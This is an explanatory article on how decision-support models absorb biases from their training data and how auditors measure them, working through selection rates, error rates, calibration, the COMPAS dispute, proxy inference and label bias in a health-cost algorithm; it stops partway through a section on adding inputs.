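# Detecting and justifying biases learned from training data in deployed decision-support AI

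## What does it mean for a decision-support model to have learned a bias?

Decision-support software gives a person a score, ranking or recommendation and leaves the decision to them. Hospitals, employers, lenders and public agencies use it for decisions about patients, job applicants, borrowers and claimants. Much of this software contains a machine-learning model, whose developers fitted its scoring rule to records of past cases instead of writing it by hand. If those records are skewed, the fitted rule tends to carry the skew over to new people. A learned bias is a systematic skew in a model's outputs that comes from its training data, whether or not the skew is unfair.

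### Who decides, the person or the software?

In medicine the usual tool is a risk score, such as an estimate of how likely an inpatient is to get worse, which a doctor or nurse weighs along with everything else about the patient. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* reports that 71% of US acute care hospitals had predictive AI in their electronic records in 2024. In hiring, software scores and ranks CVs and a recruiter works from the list. In lending, a credit agency turns someone's financial history into a probability of repayment, which a bank consults when deciding whether to lend.

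The public benefits example comes from the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). People waiting for their first payment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes a model that estimates the probability that each request is fraudulent. Requests with a high estimate go to an employee, who approves or declines them.

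A decision is fully automatic when the model's output takes effect without anyone weighing the case. In practice, the line between this and decision support is blurred. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes in *Meaningful human involvement* a manager who receives candidates marked red, amber or green. She has every candidate's full answers, but she reads the green ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting those candidates. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated decisions. After talking to more than 30 employers, it concluded in *Recruitment rewired* that many were probably making such decisions, and its *Key findings* add that some may wrongly class their tools as decision support. The employers volunteered to talk, so these findings do not establish a national rate.

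The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly about the credit agency SCHUFA in December 2023. The dispute was over whether a score can itself be a decision, and the court relied on the finding that lenders draw "strongly" on the score, so a poor one nearly always leads to a refusal (Verfassungsblog, 2023). American law applies a related test to clinical software. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, lists the conditions under which a program escapes regulation as a medical device. One is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and need not rely primarily on it.

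This matters for bias because a person who accepts a score without question passes on any bias in it. To try to prevent this, the DWP doesn't show its employees the risk rating or tell them that the model picked a request, and it also gives them a control group of other requests. The employees therefore can't defer to the score, but the model still chooses whose request gets checked, and an honest claimant it flags waits a median of one day longer for the money. So a learned bias can disadvantage people, though not by much here, even when a human makes every decision.

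### How training works

Training data can be thought of as a table in which each row is a past case. Most columns are inputs, the facts available at the time of the decision, and one column is the label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. For the DWP's model, the inputs are characteristics of the claim, and the label comes from what happened to earlier requests for an advance.

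Training starts from a rule with adjustable numbers. In the simplest kind of rule, each input has a weight, and the score is a weighted sum that the software converts into a probability. The training procedure measures how far the rule's predictions are from the labels, then adjusts the weights to reduce the average error. It repeats this until further adjustments no longer reduce the error.

That calculation does not depend on why an input and a label go together. Suppose staff refused requests from people in shared housing more often than other requests. The weight on shared housing goes up by the same amount whether fraud was more common there or staff were just more suspicious of those people.

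The ordinary accuracy check won't catch the problem either. Developers hold back part of the table and test the finished rule on it, but the held-back rows have the same history as the rest. A rule that reproduces the staff's suspicion will score well against labels that the same suspicion produced. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes this point about poorly chosen labels, explaining that standard validation tests whether the model predicts the label but doesn't test whether the label measures what matters.

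### Three things people call bias

Arguments about biased models often go wrong because the word covers three different claims.

In statistics, a model is biased if its outputs consistently miss in the same direction. The error need not differ between groups. For example, a model fitted only to winter admissions might overstate everyone's risk of pneumonia in July.

A disparity is a measured difference between groups in outputs, errors or outcomes, before any judgement of its cause or fairness. The groups that matter most are those defined by a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability that the law restricts as a basis for treating people differently. A disparity can exist without a tilt. If older inpatients die more often, an accurate model will give them higher risk scores. A model can also be tilted without a disparity in its scores, as when it gives men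 and women the same average score although the women in that hospital are sicker.

Calling a disparity unfair is a moral or legal judgement that can't be derived from the data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines historical bias as a variable's dependence on a sensitive characteristic when "in principle it should not" depend on it, so applying the definition requires such a judgement. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), by Harini Suresh and John Guttag of MIT, gives the example of an image search for "CEO". In 2018, 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives were women, so a search that returned 5% women would match the actual proportion, but people could still reasonably object to it.

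The DWP's figures show that the three do not always occur together. Its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers April 2024 to March 2025. The model flagged requests from non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as those from UK nationals, but flagged requests from the two groups were declined at about the same rate. (The department says that nationality is not a protected characteristic, although the Equality Act 2010 includes it in the definition of race.) For claimants aged 55 to 65, the flag rate was 2.8 times that for claimants aged 35 to 44, but staff confirmed the older group's flags only 0.58 times as often. The age figures are better evidence of a tilt because the extra flags were more often wrong, at least if the staff's decisions are a fair guide to who was committing fraud. The department saw "minimal concern" of discrimination overall but decided to retrain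 the model because of both results.

### How skewed data become a learned bias

Knowing where a bias came from helps because different sources need different repairs. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a model that rates female job candidates lower, so he tries the same approach and collects more records of women. This doesn't help, because his labels are ratings by human assessors, and more ratings from the same source contain the same prejudice.

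The colleague's problem is that the recorded decisions reflect past discrimination. The standard real example is Amazon's hiring tool, which was widely reported in 2018. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes the tool's data as a faithful record of an unjust world.

A model can learn a bias when its training data contain too few cases from a group. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used image collection, came from the United States and about 2% from India. Suresh and Guttag cite a test in which a classifier trained on ImageNet did worse at recognising bridegrooms in pictures from countries such as India and Pakistan.

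Developers can also choose a bad label. A court wants to know who will commit a crime, but nobody records crime as such, so, as *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) notes, the models learn to predict arrests instead. (A well-known American health algorithm used the cost of care in place of the need for it.)

Differences in how much data is missing for each group are easier to overlook. People who have trouble getting to a doctor have less information in their medical records, so a model may score them as healthier than they are.

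Finally, a model can learn shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task, such as a hospital's marker on an X-ray. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* (Tseng, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on tissue slides that look different depending on which centre stained them. If one centre treats the sickest patients, its stain predicts disease. If that centre also serves mostly one ethnic group, the shortcut biases the model by ethnicity.

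Other lists are longer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists nine sources of bias, and Hofmann (2025), in *Biases in AI*, sorts biases in healthcare into input, system and application bias. Many of the additional entries concern what people do after collecting the data, such as compressing a model in a way that makes it less accurate for minorities.

Wrong labels may bias a model more than having too few cases from a group, which is usually considered the most damaging problem. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia et al., 2025) deliberately corrupted the training portion of seven public datasets and tested the resulting models on uncorrupted data. Its main measure was the gap between two groups in the true positive rate, the share of people with the good outcome whom the model correctly identifies. Removing 80% of the disadvantaged group from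 training changed that gap by at most 0.03. Falsifying labels had a much larger effect. In a census dataset, relabelling a fifth of the high-income women as low earners raised the gap between men and women from 0.08 to 0.21.

"Undamaged" here only means the original data, whose labels may already have been biased. Five of the seven datasets are plain tables, where a few hundred cases may be enough to fit a simple rule, so the result may not carry over to faces or voices, though a set of skin photographs behaved in much the same way. Ceccon and colleagues also suggest that, when labels are slightly biased, leaving the disadvantaged group out of training can be the better choice. Six of their eight comparisons lean that way, but in only one is the difference larger than the variation between repeated runs.

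### Why deleting the protected attribute fails

Deleting the column for race or sex before training does not prevent bias, because other variables can act as proxies for the deleted one, as a postcode can for race. Computer scientists call deleting the column "fairness through unawareness".

A hypothetical lender has records on 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, all equally able to repay. Its loan officers approved 50% of group A and 25% of group B. The town has two districts, and the groups mostly live in different ones.

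| District | Applicants from A | Applicants from B | Approved in the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 80 | 20 | 45 of 100 |
| West | 20 | 80 | 30 of 100 |

The lender deletes the group column and trains a model on district alone, with past approval as the label. The best available rule gives everyone in the East a score of 45% and everyone in the West 30%. The lender then recommends a loan to anyone who scores above 40%, which includes everyone in the East and therefore 80% of group A and 20% of group B. The officers favoured group A by two to one, and the model favours it by four to one without being given group membership. The disparity grows because the cut-off turns a modest difference in scores between districts into approval for only one of them.

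Real datasets have dozens of columns, which together can reveal a person's group even when no single column does. Ceccon and colleagues measured this by training a second model to predict the protected attribute from the remaining inputs. On their scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. The second model scored 0.93 for sex in the census data and 0.998 for sex in a set of chest X-rays, which have no columns to delete.

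They also found that the harm from false labels depends on the strength of the proxies. When every high-earning woman in the census training data was relabelled as a low earner, the gap reached 0.55, although the model never had sex as an input. In an employment dataset where the other columns revealed little about ethnicity (0.68), relabelling the minority group in the same way widened the gap only from 0.05 to 0.09. That model could not tell the groups apart well enough to mark down only one of them, and the advantaged group's true positive rate also fell. Removing the strongest proxies one by one weakened the effect in the census data. Thorough removal can therefore help, but a column that reveals someone's group may also be one the decision needs, as income is for a loan.

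The DWP's model may be a current example. In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, reported in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* that the department had convinced it that "nationality, or similar" is not a risk factor in the model. If that was already true in 2024–25, other characteristics of the claims produced the 2.27-fold difference in flags. But the department gave this assurance after announcing the retraining, so it may describe a later version of the model.

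Deleting the attribute also prevents anyone from measuring the disparity. The DWP could check only one protected characteristic, age, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its optional equality questions.

### What a language model brings with it

The models discussed so far learned from records of the decision they support, but a large language model learns first from general text. Its developer trains it to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which is called pretraining, and then adjusts it using example answers and people's ratings of its output. An employer who uses such a model to rank CVs has usually not trained it. An audit of the employer's own hiring records could miss the model's biases, because its associations between names and occupations, or between a style of writing and competence, came from text that the employer did not choose and cannot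 inspect. If the employer then fine-tunes the model, that is, trains it further on the firm's past decisions, any skew in those decisions is added to the biases the model already had.

Buyers of ordinary risk scores rarely see the training data either. Among US hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, 80% got at least some of it from the company that supplies their electronic records. But a risk score is trained on one label and a definite set of past patients, and a hospital can ask the vendor about both. Pretraining text has no label for "suitable for this job", so the employer cannot ask the developer an equivalent question.

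Proxies are also harder to remove from prose than from a table. The ICO (2024) audited AI recruitment tools and found that some inferred candidates' gender and ethnicity from their names. When a language model reads a whole CV, removing the name still leaves other possible proxies, such as the candidate's school, sports club, employment gaps and wording.

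## What does comparing results across groups show?

The simplest way to look for a learned bias is to run a model on many people and compare the results group by group. This works on any model, including a language model whose pretraining text the auditor will never see, because the auditor needs only the outputs, each person's group and, for some measures, what happened to each person afterwards. But there are several sensible ways to make the comparison, and the same model can do well on one and badly on another.

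A hypothetical bank wants to offer some customers a higher credit limit. Its model gives each customer either a 60% or a 10% risk of missing a payment in the next year, and the bank plans to make the offer to everyone at 10%. To test the model, the bank scores 2,000 customers from an earlier year and looks up which of them missed a payment.

| | 60% score, missed a payment | 60% score, paid | 10% score, missed a payment | 10% score, paid |
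|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (1,000) | 360 | 240 | 40 | 360 |
| Group B (1,000) | 120 | 80 | 80 | 720 |

The base rate, meaning the share of the group that missed a payment, is 40% in group A and 20% in group B.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The selection rate is the number of people selected divided by the number considered. The bank would select 400 of the 1,000 people in group A (40%) and 800 of the 1,000 in group B (80%). The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so group A's is 40/80, or 0.5.

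Under the four-fifths rule, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination. American federal agencies adopted the rule for hiring in 1978, and auditors have since applied it to other decisions. It is only a rule of thumb, and in a small firm one extra hire can move the ratio across 0.8. The ratio also depends on which result counts as being selected. If a bank approves 98% of one group and 94% of another, the impact ratio for approvals is 0.96, well above the threshold, but the bank refuses the second group three times as often.

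A bigger limitation is that neither number depends on whether the scores were right. Group A's ratio would still be 0.5 if the two groups had been equally reliable and the model had exaggerated group A's risk.

### Error rates, predictive value and calibration

To check the scores, the bank has to compare them with whether each customer paid. By convention, a "positive" is someone for whom the model predicts the event, which here is a missed payment, so being a positive is bad for the customer. True positives (TP) are customers with a high score who missed a payment, and false positives (FP) are those with a high score who paid. False negatives (FN) had a low score and missed a payment, while true negatives (TN) had a low score and paid.

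| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 240/600 = 40% | 80/800 = 10% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | FN / (FN + TP) | 40/400 = 10% | 80/200 = 40% |
| Predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 360/600 = 60% | 120/200 = 60% |

A model satisfies equalised odds if its false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) are each the same in every group. The bank's model is far from satisfying this, since a reliable customer in group A is four times as likely as one in group B to miss out on the offer.

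However, the model is calibrated, meaning that P(outcome | score = s, group = g) = s for every score s and every group g. In both groups, 60% of people with the high score and 10% of people with the low score missed a payment.

Calibration and equal predictive value are the same here only because the model has two levels. Predictive value averages over everyone above the cut-off. If a score has many levels and one group has more people far above the cut-off, that group will have a higher predictive value even though each score means the same for everyone.

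### Why the measures conflict

The bank's result is not a quirk of the numbers. Call the base rate p and the size of the group N. Then pN people have the outcome, and the model catches a share 1 − FNR of them, so there are pN(1 − FNR) true positives. For each true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives, which follows from the definition of PPV. Dividing the false positives by the (1 − p)N people who do not have the outcome gives:

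FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This is 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.9 = 0.40 for group A and 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.10 for group B.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this formula to show that two groups with the same predictive value and different base rates cannot have the same error rates. The first factor differs between the groups, so at least one of the error rates must differ too. If the bank cut group B's false negative rate to 10%, the same as group A's, and kept the predictive value at 60%, group B's false positive rate would rise to 15%, still far below group A's 40%. If the bank gave group B both of group A's error rates, a high score in group B would be right only 36% of the time.

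### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known example of this conflict is COMPAS, a risk score from the company Northpointe. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial. Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016), in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, examined it for the news organisation ProPublica. They matched the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 to criminal records by name and date of birth, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and they treated 5 and above as high risk.

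| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, since those who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a high score. Northpointe replied that error rates were the wrong test and that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups. Other researchers defended COMPAS because it was calibrated. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) reports that among defendants with a score of 7, 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants reoffended.

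Both sides had calculated correctly. With base rates of 51% and 39%, a score with equal predictive value was bound to have unequal error rates. If the groups had matched on the other two factors in the formula, the difference in base rates would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mostly because the score also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend.

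Chouldechova calculated that lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants, while holding predictive value at 59%, would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants from 28% to around 70%. She thought it might sometimes be better to let predictive values differ between the groups, because even a small difference leaves much more room to bring the error rates together.

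*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had made a mistake in building its two-year dataset, which inflated the share of reoffenders from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake hardly affects the error rates, because each is calculated among reoffenders alone or non-reoffenders alone, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. It does affect the predictive values, so the 63% and 59% in the table are probably too high.

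A calibration check can also reveal a fault in a model, as it did when researchers compared COMPAS scores for men and women. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) found that women with a score of 7 reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. A judge who relied on the scores alone would therefore have detained some women who were less likely to reoffend than men the judge released. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County was not using it.

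### How general is the conflict?

Chouldechova's formula applies to a score with a cut-off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a version that needs no cut-off in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three conditions: the score is calibrated in each group, people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and people who do not have the outcome also get the same average score in both groups.

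The core of the argument is short. Let y be the average score of the people in a group who have the outcome, and x the average score of those who do not. If the score is calibrated, the average over the whole group must equal the base rate, so py + (1 − p)x = p. Rearranging gives:

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

In the bank's data, y is 0.55 and x is 0.30 for group A, and y is 0.40 and x is 0.15 for group B. If the two groups had the same x and y but different base rates, the factor p/(1 − p) would differ between them. The equation could then hold for both groups only if y were 1 and x were 0, which means the model predicts perfectly. A score can therefore satisfy all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

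Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that even nearly satisfying the conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores were produced, so it applies to a panel of doctors as well as to software.

Equal base rates make it possible to satisfy all three conditions, but a useful score may still fail to. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues simulated two populations with the same average risk, one of which had more high-risk people. Applying the same cut-off to both gave that population a higher false positive rate.

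### Is a gap in error rates evidence of bias?

Corbett-Davies and Goel think a difference in error rates between groups is usually poor evidence of unfairness. On their view, a fair decision-maker estimates everyone's risk as accurately as possible and then applies the same cut-off to everyone. Whether someone has done this depends on how they treat people near the cut-off, or margin. An error rate is an average that also includes people far from the cut-off, so it depends on how risk is distributed within the group. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

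For example, the bank treats everyone with a 60% score alike, regardless of group. Group A still has the higher false positive rate because three times as many of its members have that score.

Real data show the same pattern. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues trained their own model to predict violent reoffending among 3,377 Broward defendants, without using race as an input, and applied a single cut-off that would detain 30% of them. The false positive rate was 32% for Black defendants and 14% for white defendants. They then looked for the best rule that would equalise the false positive rates and still detain 30%. They estimated that under this rule, released defendants would commit 7% more violent crime, and 14% of those detained would be people the single cut-off would have released.

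A group's false positive rate can also fall for bad reasons. Corbett-Davies and Goel deliberately blurred the risk estimates for Black defendants by averaging high-risk and low-risk people together. They measured the damage by the AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random person who has the outcome above a random person who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The two groups' false positive rates became equal only when the AUC for Black defendants had dropped from 0.76 to 0.57. By then the people in detention were, as they put it, "simply unlucky". They also imagine that prosecutors bring many more Black people to court for minor drug offences and that the courts then release them. These new defendants would have low scores and would mostly not reoffend, so the false positive rate for Black defendants would fall even though the policy had harmed them.

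These are good reasons not to treat a gap as proof of bias, but error rates still have some value.

The first concerns who is harmed by mistakes. Chouldechova considers a court that gives everyone above the cut-off a longer sentence. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average difference in sentence between the groups is the extra length of the sentence multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. These people may still object to a longer sentence even if the cut-off was the same for everybody. Longer criminal records do not explain the whole gap in Broward County. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.72 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

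Error rates can also reveal discrimination that a calibration check misses. Suppose the bank ignored everything it knew about the individuals in group A and gave all 1,000 of them the group's average risk, 40%. The score would still be calibrated, because 40% of them do miss a payment. But nobody in group A would get the offer, including the 400 people whom the fuller model had put at 10%, and the group's false positive rate would rise from 40% to 100%. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this point and give a similar example of a bank that scores people only by neighbourhood. So a gap in error rates is at least a good reason to ask whether the model has worse information about one of the groups.

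Finally, the infra-marginality argument depends on the recorded outcomes being accurate. If the police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, the base rates are wrong, and so is every measure that relies on them. Corbett-Davies and Goel concede that this may be the most serious obstacle.

Predictive values are infra-marginal too, so a group's flags can be wrong more often either because it faces a lower cut-off or because it has a lower base rate. But a lower base rate alone probably doesn't explain the DWP's wrong flags on older claimants, because it would normally have led to fewer flags on them, not more.

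In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, the later version of the critique, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) go further and recommend judging a decision rule by its consequences. Their main example is a college that values both academic preparation and diversity. They show that imposing several popular fairness definitions would leave the college with a class that is both less prepared and less diverse than one it could have chosen directly. Lawmakers have also been drawn to such definitions. A 2019 Idaho bill, which did not pass, would have required pretrial risk scores to have equal error rates across groups.

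Public opinion does not settle the question either. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to rate the fairness of hypothetical cancer-detection models for two racial groups. Participants preferred equal accuracy when they had no information about how well a model could do on each group separately, or when it did equally well on both. When it did better on one group, they tended to rate a model that kept the difference as fairer, though less so if they attributed the difference to unbalanced data. The researchers recruited mostly through a university's computing department, student residences and data-science groups, so the participants' views may differ from those of patients.

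### Groups within groups

Checking one attribute at a time can hide a disparity. Suppose an employer interviews 60 of 100 white men, 40 of 100 white women, 40 of 100 Black men and 60 of 100 Black women. Men and women have the same selection rate, 50%, and so do Black and white applicants. Yet the impact ratio for Black men is 40/60, or 0.67, which fails the four-fifths rule.

The best-known real case involves software that predicts gender from photographs of faces. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. New York City's audit law for hiring tools accordingly requires impact ratios for combinations of sex and ethnicity.

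Comparing combinations of characteristics is difficult because the number of groups grows quickly. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and a yes or no for disability make 80 groups and 3,160 pairs to compare. With 2,000 people, the average group has 25 members, and some of the 3,160 gaps will be large by chance. An auditor can choose which combinations to examine in advance, or leave out the smallest groups, but will then miss any disparities in the rest.

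### Auditing with fewer cases

Testing more groups takes more cases, which makes an audit more expensive. Several researchers have been trying to reduce the number of cases with active auditing, in which the auditor chooses each new case based on the answers so far rather than at random.

Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, designed such a method for language models that sort or score text. It estimates the difference in AUC between two groups. The auditor trains two small stand-in models that must both closely match every answer the audited model has given. One stand-in makes the gap between the groups as large as those answers allow, and the other makes it as small. The auditor then queries the audited model on the texts where the stand-ins disagree most, retrains the stand-ins, and repeats until their estimates of the gap are close.

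The first test of this method used a hate-speech classifier that the researchers had deliberately biased. The method needed 144 queries to get within 0.02 of the true gap, compared with 5,956 for ordinary sampling balanced across the groups. In a more realistic second test, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini guessed people's professions from their biographies, and the method needed 340 queries compared with 1,748. With a looser target of 0.05, the figures were 148 and 212, so the method helps most when an auditor needs a precise answer.

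This method reduces the number of model queries an audit needs, but not the number of labels. Hartmann and colleagues assume that the auditor already has the true answer and the group for each text in a pool of about 50,000. For a hospital or a lender, labels are usually harder to get than model outputs, because running the model costs almost nothing and finding out what happened to people is slow.

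An older remedy suits that situation better. The bank could score all 2,000 customers, look up the outcome for only 100 random people in each combination of group and score, and scale the results up. It would need 400 outcomes instead of 2,000. If 10 of the 100 low-scoring people it checked in group B had missed a payment, it would estimate 80 among all 800. This estimate is less precise than a full count. The sample might by chance contain 5 such people, or 16, so the estimated false negative rate could range from about 25% to 52%.

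Auditors can also get around the shortage of labels by measuring only selection rates, which don't depend on outcomes. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) does this for any number of groups at once, looking for the largest gap between any two. The auditor submits data on one person from each group, and the model's owner reveals only how the decisions differ, which makes it harder for the auditor to copy the model. The auditor keeps track of which patterns of differences fit the answers so far and asks only about sets of people for whom those patterns would lead to different answers.

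After 1,000 queries, their method was generally more accurate than random sampling on models they had trained on three public datasets, including COMPAS. They also designed a version for owners who lie to hide a disparity. It repeats each query for similar people and takes the most common answer, so it works only if honest answers outnumber false ones.

### When nobody has recorded the group

All these methods require the auditor to know which group each person belongs to. Often nobody has asked, or too few people have answered, as happened at the DWP. Even when a person's group is recorded, it may be someone else's opinion. The race data in the COMPAS dispute, for example, came from the sheriff's office. The best solution is to ask people, preferably while keeping their answers from whoever makes the decision. The EU's AI Act lets some developers use sensitive data to look for bias.

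Otherwise auditors estimate. The usual American method combines a person's surname with their address, using census tables and Bayes' rule:

P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

Suppose that half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and that someone with that surname lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 1 in 1,000 of the country's Black residents and 1 in 4,000 of its white residents. The odds that this person is Black are then four to one, a probability of 80%. The method assumes that, within each group, surname is unrelated to where people live. It is less reliable for people who took a spouse's surname, and it cannot be used to infer disability.

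The estimates also distort the disparity, in a direction that is hard to predict. In the earlier hypothetical, a lender served two districts, and 80% of applicants in the East belonged to group A while 80% in the West belonged to group B. Its loan officers favoured group A, and its model looked only at the district. An auditor who knows only each applicant's district and the make-up of the two districts can either assign everyone to their most likely group, or count each person in the East as 0.8 of a member of group A and 0.2 of a member of group B, and the reverse in the West.

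| Approval rates, A and B | True | Most likely group | Fractional counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officers | 50% and 25% | 45% and 30% | 42% and 33% |
| Model | 80% and 20% | 100% and 0% | 80% and 20% |

Fractional counting measures the model's disparity exactly, because the model treated everyone in a district the same. It hides most of the officers' discrimination, because they favoured group A within each district, which addresses don't reveal. The officers' measured impact ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.79, just short of the 0.8 required by the four-fifths rule. Assigning people to their most likely group understates the officers' disparity and exaggerates the model's. An auditor who doesn't know whether decisions followed people's addresses or their group can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low, unless at least some applicants have stated their group so the estimate can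 be checked against their answers.

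## What if the recorded outcomes are themselves biased?

Error rates, predictive values and calibration are all calculated as if the recorded outcomes were correct. If the records miss more cases in one group than in another, a model that also misses those cases can still pass an audit.

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients in each of two groups, A and B, and 200 people in each group need extra care. Doctors have recorded that need for 180 people in group A but only 120 in group B, perhaps because group B lives further from the clinic. A model learns the records perfectly and flags those 300 people.

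| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who need care | 200 | 200 |
| People with a recorded need, all flagged | 180 | 120 |
| Detection rate according to the records | 100% | 100% |
| True detection rate | 90% | 60% |

Judged against the records, the model makes no mistakes, so it satisfies both equalised odds and calibration. But it actually misses 10% of the people who need care in group A and 40% in group B. Its selection rates, 18% for group A and 12% for group B, give an impact ratio of 0.67, which fails the four-fifths rule. The clinic could defend this difference, however, by citing its records, which show that group A needs more care.

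The same audit would penalise a better model that found all 400 people in need. The model would seem to make 20 false positives in group A and 80 in group B, so its measured predictive value would be 90% for A and 60% for B. An auditor might conclude that it overestimated group B's needs.

### The health-cost algorithm

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so they use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used product at a large academic hospital. They had scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. Unlike most outside auditors, they also had the software's inputs and knew the outcome it was trained to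 predict.

The software used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked family doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

The score was roughly calibrated as a prediction of cost. Black patients in the top 5% of scores went on to have average costs of $35,541, compared with $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

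Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year than White patients' care. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other possible reasons, such as transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. Black patients were so much sicker that their care still cost more on average, $8,442 compared with $7,540, so a simple comparison of spending would not have revealed the problem.

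To measure the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing white patients above the 97th percentile with Black patients below it who had more chronic illnesses, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified for extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase measures the size of the gap but doesn't predict what a better model would achieve, because the swaps used patients' race and the illnesses they turned out to have.

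Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while choosing those predicted to be sickest would have given 26.9%.

### Changing the label

The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data. The models had the same inputs, again without race, and differed only in the label.

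| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% of scores | Share of all chronic illnesses in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The illness model was worse at finding expensive patients, which matters if the programme exists to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues think cost was a reasonable label for that purpose, and an industry evaluation of the ten most widely used algorithms had judged them all by how well they predicted cost. This kind of bias is hard to notice because ordinary design choices can produce it.

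The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. It counted 48,772 more active chronic illnesses among Black patients than among white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company changed the label to a combination of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

A count of chronic illnesses is a better label than cost, but it can miss undiagnosed illness, such as diabetes in someone who rarely sees a doctor. If missed diagnoses are more common among Black patients, the real gap was larger than the recorded 4.8 against 3.8 illnesses, and a model trained on diagnoses would keep part of the bias.

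### Why more inputs can make a score worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that giving a model every available input can make its predictions worse when the label is biased. Developers often do this because they assume that useless inputs will have no effect after training. The paper's main example is a model that predicts arrests when the court wants to know about crime.

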